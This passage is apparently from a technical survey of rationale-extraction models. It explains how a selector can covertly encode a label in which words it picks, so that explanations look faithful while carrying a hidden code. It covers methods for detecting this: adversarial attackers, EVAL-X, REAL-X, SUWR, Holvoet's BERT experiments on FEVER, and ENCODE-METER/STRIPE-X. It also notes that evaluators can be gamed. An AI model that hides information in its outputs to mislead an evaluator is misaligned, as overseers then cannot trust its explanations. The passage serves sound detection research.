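A test by Liu and colleagues suits this code better. They train an attacker, a second selector that reads a review and picks the tokens most likely to make the existing predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can pick a full stop from a negative review. On three sets of beer reviews, with about 20% of the text selected, the attacker succeeded very often against the standard 2016 design.

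They also use the attacker to improve training by teaching the predictor to give both labels a probability of 0.5 whenever it receives the attacker's selection. The attacker's success rate then fell to around 50%. With about 10% of the text selected, the F1 score for agreement with the text people highlighted as describing appearance rose from 48.8 to 57.8 out of 100.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the standard predictor had learned trivial patterns. The full stop example makes this plausible, but the success rate could also be high because many reviews are mixed. If a negative review includes "a lovely colour" before a complaint about the foam, the attacker can pick those words, and a predictor that relies on their meaning *should* call them positive. Someone would have to read the attacker's selections to find out how often this happened.

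They consider mixed reviews mainly to show that the extra training won't ruin an honest predictor. Suppose the selector picks "a lovely colour" from positive reviews, and the attacker picks it equally often from negative ones. The predictor's target is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, which averages to 0.75, so it still treats the phrase as positive. The attacker can therefore still succeed with that phrase, and some of the remaining 50% could be honest responses to mixed reviews. The fall to 50% also isn't independent evidence that the code is gone, because the training directly targets the attacker's selections.

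Even a predictor that passed all of these tests could be paired with a dominant selector. If the selector chose "disappointed" because of "Iran", changing the selection can't reveal this, since the predictor would respond to "disappointed" in the same way whatever the reason for choosing it.

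## Scoring rationales with an independent predictor

If a selector's rationales rely on a code, a predictor that never trained on them can't decode it, so it should be less accurate than the selector's own predictor. With the punctuation code, for example, the selector's own predictor gets 90% of the labels right from a comma or full stop, but a predictor that has only learned how commas relate to labels in ordinary reviews would get about 50%. Both predictors should do well on a rationale like "would not buy", so a large drop in accuracy suggests that the choice of tokens was carrying the label.

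The hard part is training the independent predictor. Its training texts must be mostly blank, like the rationales it will score, but they must not expose it to the selector's code for the predicted label.

### Full-text models and retrained models

The simplest choice is a classifier trained only on full texts. It can't have learned the selector's code, but it may respond oddly to blanks. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this problem with images in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour reduced a standard network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was therefore still there, and the original network failed mainly because the altered images were unfamiliar.

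Text classifiers may be less fragile. When Hsia and colleagues gave a BERT classifier a random 10% of the tokens in each film review, the probability it assigned to its original prediction fell by only 0.06 on average. The reviews may be so repetitive that a tenth of the tokens is enough to classify them, or the classifier may stay confident whatever the input.

Recent work on text still relies on this kind of predictor. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) scores rationales with the classifier they are meant to explain, and replaces the removed words with padding tokens, which normally fill the end of short texts. The method in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* searches each court decision for a short selection that preserves the classifier's prediction when padding replaces the rest. The classifier is not trained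 together with a selector, so the two cannot develop a code. But a search through many possible selections may find one that preserves the prediction only because the classifier reacts strangely to padding.

This is why Hooker and colleagues developed ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which removes the top-ranked pixels, trains a new network on the result and checks whether accuracy falls faster than with a random ranking. They tried it on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, using a ranking that deliberately put the useless features at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed features, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until they had removed all twelve useless features, which showed that the ranking was bad.

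Retraining works much less well when the selection may contain a code, because the new predictor can learn the code too. Hooker and colleagues mention that if a model ignores some inputs by design, those inputs have to be masked before retraining. In a rationale model, this masking leaves only the rationale, with any code intact. Later work found other problems with ROAR on images, including the bias related to blurriness that *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes.

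### Training on random masks

Jethani and colleagues designed EVAL-X to become familiar with blanks without learning any selector's code. Its training maximises

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ E_r [ log eval(y | m(x, r)) ]

This resembles the objective for joint training, but a random mask r replaces the selector's mask, and there is no penalty on length. The training loop is short:

1. Draw a batch of texts with their labels.
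2. For every token in every text, flip a fair coin. Keep the token if the coin lands heads and blank it out if it lands tails.
3. Compute the log-probability that EVAL-X gives to each correct label.
4. Adjust the weights of EVAL-X to raise the average.
5. Repeat with new texts and new coin flips until training converges.

To test a rationale model, a researcher runs its selector on new texts, gives the rationales to EVAL-X, and compares EVAL-X's accuracy with that of the model's own predictor.

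EVAL-X can't learn a code because the coin flips don't depend on the text or its label. Under the first-word or last-word code, "again" alone in slot 10 means that the review is negative. During EVAL-X's training, the mask that reveals only slot 10 is just as likely for a positive ten-word review as for a negative one, so the position tells EVAL-X nothing. In symbols, for any set of positions v with words w,

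p(y | x_v = w, r = v) = p(y | x_v = w)

The objective is an average over all possible masks, and for each mask the log term is highest when EVAL-X outputs the probability on the right. This probability is also the right-hand side of Puli and colleagues' definition of encoding. A perfectly trained EVAL-X would therefore predict from the selected words as if they had been picked at random.

| Outside predictor | Trains on | Likely accuracy on the punctuation code | Main weakness |
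|---|---|---|---|
| Full-text model | complete texts | about 50% | blanks are unfamiliar |
| Retrained model | this selector's choices | about 90% | learns the code |
| EVAL-X | randomly masked texts | about 50% | must learn to predict from a huge number of different masks |

### REAL-X

Random masks can also help to train the rationale model itself. In the standard design, as *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) sets it out, the selector and the predictor minimise the same prediction error on the same selections. Jethani and colleagues propose REAL-X, which separates the two:

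- The predictor maximises E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ E_r [ log pred(y | m(x, r)) ], using random masks r.
- The selector maximises E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ E_{s ∼ sel(x)} [ log pred(y | m(x, s)) − λ‖s‖₀ ], using its own masks s, where ‖s‖₀ is the number of selected tokens.

The selector still learns from the predictor's output, but the predictor never trains on the selector's choices. Suppose the selector starts choosing commas for negative reviews. The predictor's output for a lone comma stays near 0.5, so the selector gains nothing and has to select words that are informative by themselves. The two models can train at the same time, or the predictor can finish training first. Jethani and colleagues found that both approaches perform similarly.

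On the synthetic data with eleven features, REAL-X always selected the control-flow feature, while L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases. But irrelevant features made up 2.6% to 10.7% of REAL-X's selections, compared with 1.1% to 3.1% for INVASE.

### Handwritten digits and chest X-rays

Jethani and colleagues then compared REAL-X with three joint methods on images. One of these, BASE-X, uses the same optimisation procedure as REAL-X but trains its predictor on the selector's own choices, so comparing the two shows whether any advantage comes from the random masks or from a better optimiser. The table gives percentage accuracy on handwritten digits, followed by radiologists' average ranking of each method on chest X-rays, where 1 is best.

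| Method | Digits, own predictor | Digits, EVAL-X | Radiologists' rank, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 | 3.57 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 | 2.85 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 | 2.29 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 | 1.08 |

L2X gives the clearest result. Its selector passed on a single pixel, from which EVAL-X identified only 11.4% of the digits, about the same as always predicting "1", the most common digit in the test set. BASE-X also seemed to use a code for some digits, since it marked 1 and 7 by selecting very few pixels or none.

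The X-ray task was to tell an enlarged heart from a normal one. Jethani and colleagues used 5,600 images, almost evenly split between the two, and the methods selected squares of 16 by 16 pixels. A classifier given the whole image was 78.0% accurate. L2X reached 75.0% with its own predictor but 54.0% under EVAL-X, and BASE-X fell from 74.3% to 51.7%. INVASE scored 52.3% under EVAL-X. The test set had 300 images, so none of the EVAL-X scores for the joint methods is clearly better than guessing. REAL-X did better than all three.

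Two radiologists also ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected squares gave enough information for a diagnosis. They saw the selections in random order for each X-ray and could give ties. REAL-X was almost always first. Its selections tended to follow the edges of the heart, which is sensible because doctors diagnose the condition from the heart's width and outline.

The rankings give REAL-X a different kind of support from the accuracy scores, because radiologists can tell whether a selection contains medical evidence. They can't tell whether the predictor uses that evidence, but REAL-X's training makes this much more likely because its predictor couldn't learn a code from the selector.

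### Falls in accuracy without a code

An ideal EVAL-X would give the true probability of the label for any selection, but a real one estimates it. To test these estimates, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the 2,048 possible subsets of the eleven synthetic features. They compared EVAL-X with these models using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. EVAL-X's AUROC was 0.001 to 0.027 lower. This error is small, but it was enough to swap the order of L2X and INVASE on one of the three datasets.

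Nobody could repeat this check on the digits, because 784 pixels have 2⁷⁸⁴ subsets. EVAL-X also trains on images with about 392 visible pixels, and almost never on an image with only one. Its score for L2X is therefore an extrapolation. The conclusion still seems safe, because a single pixel, often a black one from the background, isn't enough to identify a digit.

INVASE's results are harder to interpret. Its accuracy fell by 43 points under EVAL-X, even though it selected much the same pixels for every digit, and a selection that never changes can't encode anything. Small differences between its selections may have carried some information. But much of the fall could reflect EVAL-X's weaker training on this particular set of pixels, because EVAL-X had to learn to predict from every possible set, while INVASE's predictor had specialised in one.

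Even REAL-X lost 7.1 points. Its own predictor and EVAL-X share a training objective, and neither trains on the selector's choices, so a learned code can't explain the difference. The selector probably adapted to quirks of its own predictor, choosing pixels that happened to push that network towards the right answer. So a drop of this size is weak evidence of a code.

### Codes without a fall in accuracy

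The opposite error is also possible. Suppose that 55% of the reviews containing "golden" are positive, and 45% of those containing "amber". A selector classifies the whole review with 90% accuracy, then sends a word such as "golden" if the predicted label is positive and one such as "amber" if it is negative. Most reviews contain a few words of each kind, so it can nearly always find one. Its own predictor is right 90% of the time.

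EVAL-X gives "golden" a 0.55 probability of being positive. This is only just over 0.5, but it is enough for EVAL-X to output "positive", so EVAL-X is also right 90% of the time. Accuracy doesn't fall, even though nearly all the information about the label comes from the selector's choice of word.

The log-probabilities do reveal the difference. The selector's own predictor can learn that "golden" means positive with a probability of 0.9, which gives an average of

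0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.33

while EVAL-X gets

0.9 × ln 0.55 + 0.1 × ln 0.45 = −0.62

and a pure guess would get −0.69. Researchers should therefore compare probabilities as well as accuracy, as Puli and colleagues do when they define the EVAL-X score as an average log-probability.

Something similar may have happened in Jethani and colleagues' synthetic data. On one dataset, L2X left out the control-flow feature in about three quarters of cases, yet its accuracy was higher with EVAL-X (68.4%) than with its own predictor (67.1%). Its AUROC, which depends on how the predicted probabilities rank the examples, was slightly lower with EVAL-X (0.742) than with its own predictor (0.752).

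### REAL-X with a single input

REAL-X prevents the predictor from learning a code, but the selector can still encode the label. In the earlier example with three coins, the label y usually matches a if c is 1 and b if c is 0. A predictor trained on random masks learns that when only a or only b is visible, y matches it with probability 0.7, and that c alone gives no information about y.

Suppose REAL-X may select only one coin, and the coins show a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1. The label is then 1 with a probability of 0.9. The selector's average log-probability depends on which coin it picks:

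| Selected coin | Predictor's probability that y = 1 | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.7 | −0.44 |
| b | 0.3 | −1.12 |
| c | 0.5 | −0.69 |

The best choice is a, but it would be b if c were 0. The selector therefore uses c to decide which coin to pick and then leaves c out, which is the encoding selection described earlier. The predictor never learned that selecting a means c = 1, but the selection still contains that information.

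A strict limit isn't necessary for this to happen. Selecting c together with the relevant coin would raise the average log-probability to −0.33. That is an improvement of 0.12, so a penalty of more than 0.12 per coin makes the single coin the better choice again. (Above 0.25, selecting nothing is best.)

Puli and colleagues found this behaviour in trained models. They limited REAL-X to selecting one variable on two simulated datasets in which a control-flow variable decided which of two others determined the label. On at least 80% of the inputs, REAL-X selected the variable that determined the label and left out the control-flow variable. They also limited it to one patch of the images in which a colour decides whether the top or the bottom photograph determines the label. REAL-X selected the relevant photograph and left out the colour on every image. EVAL-X can score such a selection above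 one that encodes nothing.

The limit makes this outcome hard to avoid, because one patch can't show both the colour and the animal. In *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) say that a selector leaks if its choice reveals anything about the label or the unselected inputs beyond what the selected values already reveal. This is stricter than Puli and colleagues' definition, which concerns only the label. Oosterhuis and colleagues prove, more generally, that a selector avoids leaking only if the probability of each selection depends on nothing except the selected values.

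For the three coins, let f(a), g(b) and h(c) be the probabilities of selecting each coin. Each may depend only on that coin's own value, and they must always add up to 1:

f(a) + g(b) + h(c) = 1

If a changes while b and c stay the same, g and h don't change, so f can't change either. The same argument applies to the other two coins. A selector that picks one coin without leaking must therefore use the same selection probabilities whatever the coins show. Its best option is to always pick a (or always b), which makes it right 70% of the time. The proof requires every combination of values to be possible, which isn't true of ordinary sentences, so it applies only loosely to text.

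Oosterhuis and colleagues also tested REAL-X when it could select more than one input. They used ten binary features in five pairs, and the label was the square of the number of pairs in which both features were 1. Because they knew the probability of every input, they could closely approximate the lowest error possible without leakage for each average number of selected features. REAL-X's error was lower than this, so training its predictor on random masks had not been enough to prevent leakage. The errors of L2X, INVASE and a method called TabNet were also lower.

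Karner's (2026) thesis, *Information Theory for Personalised Explainable AI*, reports a similar result on synthetic data. Karner changed L2X so that its predictor trained first on random masks and then stayed fixed while the selector trained. The task was to explain six linear models with 16 features each. A separate network that received only the masks could still predict the models' outputs, and the change brought no significant improvement. Karner says the reason is unclear.

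When Karner computed the best selections exactly, the masks revealed almost nothing about the label, so imperfect training may have caused the encoding in these models. Karner argues that exact selection rules out encoding, but this isn't true in general. In the coin example, the same criterion picks a or b depending on c.

### Selecting without access to the rest

Oosterhuis and colleagues propose SUWR, a method that avoids leakage by limiting what the selector receives. The selector starts with every input hidden and chooses the first one to reveal without any information about the example. It then decides whether to stop or reveal more, using only the inputs already revealed. It can't hide an input again after revealing it, so the inputs that stay hidden can't have influenced the selection.

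This worked well on images. On small pictures of clothing, SUWR with six patches was more accurate than a method that always reveals the same ten patches. REAL-X did worse than both methods on clothing and on digits. Oosterhuis and colleagues suspect that leakage made it overfit and that training on random masks also lowered its accuracy.

They didn't test SUWR on text, where the blind start would be awkward. The selector would have to begin at the same position, or a random one, in every review, and the rationale would have to include whatever word was there. But the rationale would then show everything the selector had used to decide where to look next. Revealing one word at a time would be slow for long documents, since each step requires another run of the selector.

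### Using EVAL-X on text

The argument for random masks applies to words as much as to pixels, but revealing half of the tokens prepares EVAL-X poorly for short rationales. In a review of 100 tokens, the probability that a random mask leaves ten or fewer visible is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, so EVAL-X would almost never train on inputs as short as a typical rationale. It would also rarely train on a single phrase surrounded by blanks, the kind of rationale that a penalty on fragments encourages.

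Both problems seem fixable. Training could vary the share of visible tokens from text to text and sometimes reveal one random span. EVAL-X still couldn't learn a code, as long as the masks didn't depend on the words or the label.

Hsia and colleagues tested EVAL-X on film reviews with their selector, which picks the words most typical of a label it has already predicted. They counted a drop of more than 10% from the original classifier's accuracy as a sign of encoding. EVAL-X scored 61.5% from one selected word and 77.6% from five, so both selections were flagged as encoded. It scored 83.7% from ten words, which was just enough to pass.

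That last result is less certain than it looks. It is an average over five versions of EVAL-X that differed only in random seed, and the spread between them was 5.4 points. In another test, where a copy of EVAL-X helped choose a single word, the spread was 11.0 points. A researcher who trained EVAL-X only once could easily reach the opposite conclusion about the same rationales.

These selections came from a fixed rule, so they don't show how far accuracy would fall for a jointly trained text model. A baseline from selections that contain no code would help interpret such a fall. One could get it by training an ordinary predictor on random tokens from each review, as many as the real selector picks. If EVAL-X does worse than this predictor on new random selections, the gap must come from EVAL-X's errors, and only a clearly larger gap for the real selector would suggest a code.

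## Withholding the text that the task requires

Almost any few words of a beer review may contain some real evidence, so it is hard to prove that the selector is encoding the label. This is easier to prove when the task requires two texts. In FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, a model receives a claim and a Wikipedia document and has to decide whether the document supports or refutes the claim. If a predictor gets most answers right without receiving the claim, the selector's choice of document words must be giving it information about the claim or the label.

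In the master's thesis *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models* (Delft University of Technology, 2025), Holvoet ran this test with BERT as both selector and predictor. Holvoet first checked that the task requires the claim. A BERT classifier that received the claim and the whole document got 92% of the test examples right. Another that was trained on the documents alone got 56%, where guessing would give about 50%.

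### Penalising the selection of the claim

Holvoet adapted a model from *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues, 2020). Its selector gives each token a probability of being selected, and training pulls these probabilities towards a target, here 10% or 20%. At test time, the selector keeps that share of the tokens, choosing the most probable. The number of selected tokens therefore depends only on the length of the text and can't encode the label.

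To keep the claim out of the rationale, Holvoet added a penalty to the training cost:

cost = −log pred(y | z ⊙ x) + KL + Σ z_t (over the tokens of the claim)

The first term is the prediction error. The KL term measures how far the selection probabilities are from the target, and the last term adds up the mask values for the claim. Selecting a single claim token adds 1 to the loss, which is more than the average error of a predictor that guesses at random (0.69).

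Holvoet trained five of these models for each target, with different random seeds. The model with the highest validation accuracy for each target selected none of the claim, yet classified 80% of the test examples correctly when keeping 10% of the text and 78% when keeping 20%. Of the other eight models, one selected 49% of the claim despite the penalty. The remaining seven selected at most 2% of it and scored between 66% and 80%. The lowest of those seven scores was ten points above the document-only classifier's.

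This is strong evidence that the selection carried information. If the selector had picked document words without regard to the claim, the predictor could not have beaten the best possible document-only classifier. BERT's 56% may be a little below that limit, and the blanks also show the claim's length, which the document-only classifier couldn't see. But neither is likely to explain a difference of 24 percentage points.

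A low document-only score doesn't show that FEVER is free of shortcuts, however. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built a dataset of sentence pairs with one code word in each sentence. Only the two code words together revealed the label, so a classifier that saw one sentence would fail, while one that saw both could get every answer right without understanding either. Holvoet's selector reads both the claim and the document, so it might also use a shortcut instead of checking the facts. Even if it did, the predictor would still depend on information from a claim it never received.

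### The verdict or the content of the claim

Holvoet concludes that the selector classifies the claim as true or false and encodes that label in the rationale. The selected words could also reveal the claim's topic to the predictor. For the claim that the composer Harris Jayaraj is Indian, a penalised model selected "Harris", "Jayaraj", "Indian" and "Telugu" from the document. If the selector tends to pick document words that also appear in the claim, "Indian" suggests that the claim was about nationality. The predictor could then learn that a selected nationality usually means "supports", because a false claim would often name a country that the document doesn't mention.

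This would still be encoding by Puli and colleagues' definition, because the choice of "Indian" gives more information about the label than the word itself does. But the predictor would do part of the fact-checking instead of only decoding the selector's predicted label.

Other examples are harder to explain this way. One claim was that the film *Wish Upon* did not star Ryan Phillipe. The penalised model selected "upon", "thriller", "ryan", "phillipe", "sydney" and "2017", and correctly answered "refutes". The actor's name also matches the claim here, so a simple matching rule would have given "supports". For a claim about the Indonesian province of Papua, six of the rationale's ten words were "papua".

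Holvoet noticed that the penalised models favoured nouns and numbers and rarely selected verbs, but could not work out the code. One attempt used Shapley Value Sampling, which estimates each token's contribution to a prediction by adding tokens in many random orders. In the examples from penalised models, every token received a very low score. The code may have been spread over many tokens, but the scores may also be unreliable, because the method is slow and Holvoet used only 20 random orders per example.

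Holvoet suspects that the mask contains the label and leaves this for future work. Jacovi and Goldberg's mask-only classifier would be one way to check. Another experiment could separate the verdict from the content by running the selector on several true claims about different facts in the same document. A classifier should be able to match the rationales to their claims if the selector passes on the content, but should find this hard if it passes on only the verdict.

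### The degree of unfaithfulness

To measure how far a selector and predictor rely on a private code, Holvoet defines a "degree of unfaithfulness":

u = acc(pred(z ⊙ x)) − acc(ind(z ⊙ x))

Here acc is accuracy and ind is an independent predictor. Holvoet uses the BERT classifier trained on full texts as ind. Both models receive the same rationale. For the best penalised models, the selector's own predictor was right 82% of the time on the validation data and the full-text classifier was right 49% of the time, so u was 0.33 with either target.

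The full-text classifier scored 49% for nine of the ten penalised models. "Supports" is the correct answer for 3,019 of the 6,122 validation examples, which is also 49%, whereas random guessing would sometimes have given 50% or 51%. The classifier therefore probably answered "supports" almost every time the claim was missing. If so, its score is weak evidence about the selected words, and u only measures how far the other predictor was above 49%. The main evidence against these models is the comparison with the document-only classifier.

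The full-text classifier got up to 88% of the answers right when the rationale included most of the claim. Blanks alone therefore don't seem to explain its failures here, though a full-text classifier can fail because it has never seen blanks.

### Leaving out the claim without a penalty

The penalty shows that a selector *can* pass on the label without the claim. Whether this happens in ordinary training is a separate matter, so Holvoet also trained seven models for each target without the penalty. The share of the claim that they selected ranged from 2% to 94%. Two of the seeds show how unpredictable this was:

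| Seed | Text kept | Claim selected | Test accuracy | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10% | 2% | 75% | 0.36 |
| 11 | 20% | 94% | 87% | 0.04 |
| 15 | 10% | 90% | 84% | 0.03 |
| 15 | 20% | 4% | 77% | 0.37 |

A random selection of 10% of the text would include about 10% of the claim, so the models that selected 2% and 4% of the claim included less of it than chance would, even though nothing in their training objective discouraged selecting it. With the 10% target, u was at least 0.27 in four of the seven runs. With the 20% target, u was above 0.20 in two of seven, perhaps because a longer rationale has more room for the claim.

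This is less surprising because the claim works much like a control-flow input, in that it determines which part of the document matters. Jethani et al. and Ellinson et al. showed that joint training can favour leaving such inputs out.

These results come from a single architecture, which Holvoet modified so that the selector could mask the claim. In the original version, Paranjape and colleagues never mask the claim or question, because they assume that the predictor needs it, and their main models select whole sentences. Those models could still encode the label in their choice of document sentences. No one seems to have published a replication of Holvoet's experiment, with this architecture or another.

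### Rationales without the document

A rationale can include most of the claim and still omit the document text that the task requires. Holvoet prints three rationales from an unpenalised model that was chosen for its high validation accuracy. For the *Wish Upon* claim, the rationale was "did not star ryan phillipe" and two separator marks. For the claim about Papua, it was most of the claim and one separator mark. The predictor had no document text in either case, so it could not have checked the claim against the document. In the third rationale, the only words from the document were the composer's name.

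Yet the unpenalised models with the highest validation accuracy, which selected 90% or more of the claim, classified 84% and 89% of the test examples correctly. If their rationales often looked like these three, the predictor must have determined the label some other way. The wording of a claim may indicate its label, for instance if refuted claims contain "not" more often. BERT may also have encoded some of the facts during its original training, which included Wikipedia. Or the selector may have encoded the predicted label in its choice of claim words.

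A classifier trained only on the claims would help to separate these explanations, but Holvoet doesn't report one. A model can sometimes predict the label well from only half of the input. In SNLI, a dataset where the task is to decide how two sentences are related, Feng and colleagues found that BERT got 70.1% right from the second sentence alone, compared with 88.3% from both. Guessing among the three labels would give about 33%.

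Chen, He and colleagues (2022), whose code Holvoet built on, report a related result in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* for a FEVER model that selects whole sentences. They inserted a misleading sentence at the start of each document. In 12% of cases, the rationale contained neither this sentence nor the evidence that people had marked. The model still labelled 77.7% of these cases correctly. Some of the other sentences may have contained evidence, but the figure suggests that a model can often predict the correct label without the text that people consider decisive.

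This limits what a low u can show. With the 10% target, the unpenalised model with the highest validation accuracy had a u of 0.03, because the full-text classifier did nearly as well on its rationales. But if both predictors relied on the wording of the claim, their agreement doesn't show whether the rationale contained the evidence. Reversing Holvoet's test could help investigate this, by penalising the selection of *document* tokens and comparing the result with a claim-only classifier.

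### Questions about short passages

Holvoet repeated the experiment on MultiRC, where a model receives a passage, a question and a possible answer, and must predict whether the answer is correct. This time the penalty applied to the question and answer. The best penalised models selected no text from either, and scored 60% on test data when keeping 20% of the text and 64% when keeping 40%.

Holvoet takes this as further evidence of encoding, but it is much weaker evidence than the FEVER result. According to Chen and colleagues, always giving the more common label would be right 54.8% of the time on this task. The penalised models scored only about five and nine points higher. Holvoet also didn't train a classifier on the passages alone, so there is no equivalent of the 56% for FEVER, and some of the difference could come from cues in the passages.

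The models without the penalty did no better, at 59% and 63%, even though the second selected 84% of the question and answer. The full-text classifier reached 74%. The joint models seem to have learned little about the task with or without the question, so this is a poor test of what happens when the question is missing.

### Training towards a full-text classifier

Holvoet's proposed remedy is another term in the training cost, called the unfaithfulness loss:

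L = (1/n) Σ (pred_i − ind_i)²

For each of n examples, the penalty is the squared difference between the two predictors' outputs on the same rationale, taken before the outputs become probabilities. One predictor is the full-text classifier, whose weights stay fixed. If the selector encodes the label in its choice of words, this classifier can't decode it, so the other predictor must either differ from the classifier's output and incur the penalty or match it and lose accuracy. The selector can avoid this tradeoff by choosing words that both predictors can use.

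Holvoet trained five models for each target with this loss and without the claim penalty. The table compares their averages with those of the seven ordinary models, calculated from the individual runs:

| | 10% kept, ordinary | 10% kept, added loss | 20% kept, ordinary | 20% kept, added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim selected | 44% | 73% | 69% | 89% |
| Full-text classifier, validation | 62% | 71% | 76% | 85% |
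| Own predictor, validation | 83% | 81% | 87% | 88% |
| Own predictor, test | 79% | 74% | 85% | 86% |
| u | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

Holvoet gives the second value of u as 0.08, but the five runs average 0.10. Either way, the loss roughly halved u with the 10% target and reduced it further with the 20% target. Most of the improvement came from better scores by the full-text classifier. The loss also made training more consistent, as every model selected at least 59% of the claim. With the 10% target, however, average test accuracy fell by five points, partly because one model scored only 65%.

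On MultiRC, the benefit of the added loss is hard to see. Holvoet trained one model with this loss for each target, and u was 0.04 and 0.02, compared with averages of about 0.05 and 0.02 for the ordinary models.

The lower values of u on FEVER are also partly a result of the loss, which trains the two predictors to agree, since u measures how much their accuracy differs. Holvoet seems to have used the same full-text classifier in the loss and in computing u, so a fairer test would score the rationales with a predictor that had no part in the training, such as EVAL-X. The larger share of the claim selected is better evidence of improvement because the loss has no term for the claim, although a selector trained against a full-text classifier will naturally include it.

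The loss may do little to prevent rationales that leave out the document. If a full-text classifier tends to answer "refutes" whenever its input contains "not", a selector can get that answer by sending the word without any evidence. Holvoet found that the rationales overlapped more with those marked by people. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.21 for the 10% target and from 0.24 to 0.26 for the 20% target. But models that selected more of the claim generally had higher scores, even though some of their rationales contained almost nothing from the document. The score may therefore count the claim as evidence, in which case the increase doesn't show that the selectors sent more evidence from the document.

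## Measuring what the selection adds to the selected words

Holvoet's test only works on tasks that require two texts, and accuracy under EVAL-X can fall for reasons other than a code. Puli and colleagues measure encoding more directly. By their definition, a selector encodes if knowing that it picked certain words gives information about the label beyond what the words themselves give. They measure this extra information and subtract it, with a large weight, from the EVAL-X score.

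### Weak and strong detection

Puli and colleagues set two standards for a score that ranks selectors. A score *weakly* detects encoding if no encoding selector can get the highest possible score. It *strongly* detects encoding if every selector that doesn't encode outscores every selector that does. They introduced the weak standard because Hsia and colleagues had suggested that someone could game EVAL-X by optimising selections against it.

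Scores that train a new model on the unselected text fail even the weak standard, because the selector that uses coin c to choose between coins a and b gets a perfect score from them. Puli's team calls the version with blanks ROAR and the version that deletes the selected inputs FRESH. (The second name is confusing, because Jain and colleagues' FRESH is a way to build a rationale model, and its predictor trains on the *selected* text.)

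EVAL-X does meet the weak standard. Its score is the average log-probability that an ideal EVAL-X gives to the label from the selected words alone. If v is the set of positions that the selector picks for text x, the shortfall from the best possible score is

best score − EVAL-X score = E_x [ KL( p(y | x) ‖ p(y | x_v) ) ]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. A selector with the best score must therefore pick words that give the same label probabilities as the full text. The full text also determines the selection, so knowing that the selector picked those words can't add information about the label beyond the words themselves, and the selector doesn't encode.

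This guarantee doesn't cover selectors that fall short of the best score, and a limit on length can put that score out of reach. If the selector may pick only one coin, using c to choose between a and b scores −0.44, while always picking a, which doesn't encode, scores only −0.61. EVAL-X therefore isn't a strong detector. Results can be much better without such a limit. Ellinson and colleagues confirmed that REAL-X then selects the control-flow feature every time on synthetic data.

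Accuracy can miss encoding that log-probabilities detect, as in the example with "golden" and "amber". On simulated data, Puli and colleagues found that several encoding selectors tied with the best selector on accuracy or AUROC, so EVAL-X can fail even the weak standard when it uses either of these metrics.

### ENCODE-METER and STRIPE-X

ENCODE-METER is the information that the selection gives about the label to someone who already knows the selected words:

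φ = E₍ᵥ,w₎ [ I(S_v ; y | x_v = w) ]

As in the definition of encoding, x_v = w means the words w are in positions v, and S_v is 1 if the selector picks exactly those positions. I is mutual information, and the average is over the rationales the selector produces. The result is zero if the selector doesn't encode and positive if it does.

Suppose coin a shows 1. Someone who knows only this gives y = 1 a probability of 0.7. Learning that the selector picked a raises the probability to 0.9, because c must be 1. Learning that it didn't pick a lowers the probability to 0.5. Each happens half the time, so if H(p) is the uncertainty about an event with probability p,

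φ = H(0.7) − ½ H(0.9) − ½ H(0.5) = 0.6109 − 0.1625 − 0.3466 ≈ 0.102

The unit is the nat because the calculation uses natural logarithms, and 0.102 nats is about 0.147 bits. The answer is the same if a shows 0 or if the selector picks b.

STRIPE-X subtracts this information from the EVAL-X score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − αφ

Puli and colleagues set the weight α to 20 in all their experiments. With that weight, the encoding selector scores about −0.44 − 2.04 = −2.48, and the ranking of the coin selectors changes:

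| Selection | Encodes? | EVAL-X | ENCODE-METER | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c and the coin that y usually matches | no | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| a or b alone, depending on c | yes | −0.44 | 0.102 | −2.48 |
| Always a | no | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| Always c | no | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

The score of −0.69 also serves as a threshold when the two labels are equally common. A model gets this score by giving each label a probability of 0.5 without looking at the input. If a selector doesn't encode, the probabilities that an ideal EVAL-X gives for its words are correct, so on average they can't score worse than this guess. A STRIPE-X score below −0.69 is therefore a sign of encoding even without another selector to compare it with, though a higher score doesn't rule encoding out.

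### Estimating the two terms

A researcher can estimate the EVAL-X term by training a predictor on random masks, or by using a generative model to fill in the unselected inputs many times and averaging the predictions. The better method is the one that gives the higher log-probability on held-out data.

ENCODE-METER requires a second model. Mutual information works in both directions, so instead of measuring what the selection reveals about the label, one can measure what the label reveals about the selection:

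1. Run the selector on every text and list the masks that it uses.
2. Train a classifier to predict, from the words in positions v, whether the selector picked exactly those positions. Train it both with the true label as an extra input and with a dummy value in place of the label.
3. For each rationale, draw possible labels from EVAL-X.
4. For each of these labels, compute the KL divergence between the classifier's prediction with the label and its prediction with the dummy value.
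5. Average the results.

For example, when coin a shows 1, the classifier that isn't given the label should give a 0.5 probability that the selector picked a. Given the label, this probability rises to 0.64 for y = 1 and falls to 0.17 for y = 0. The corresponding divergences are 0.041 and 0.243. EVAL-X draws y = 1 with probability 0.7 and y = 0 with probability 0.3, so the average divergence is again 0.102.

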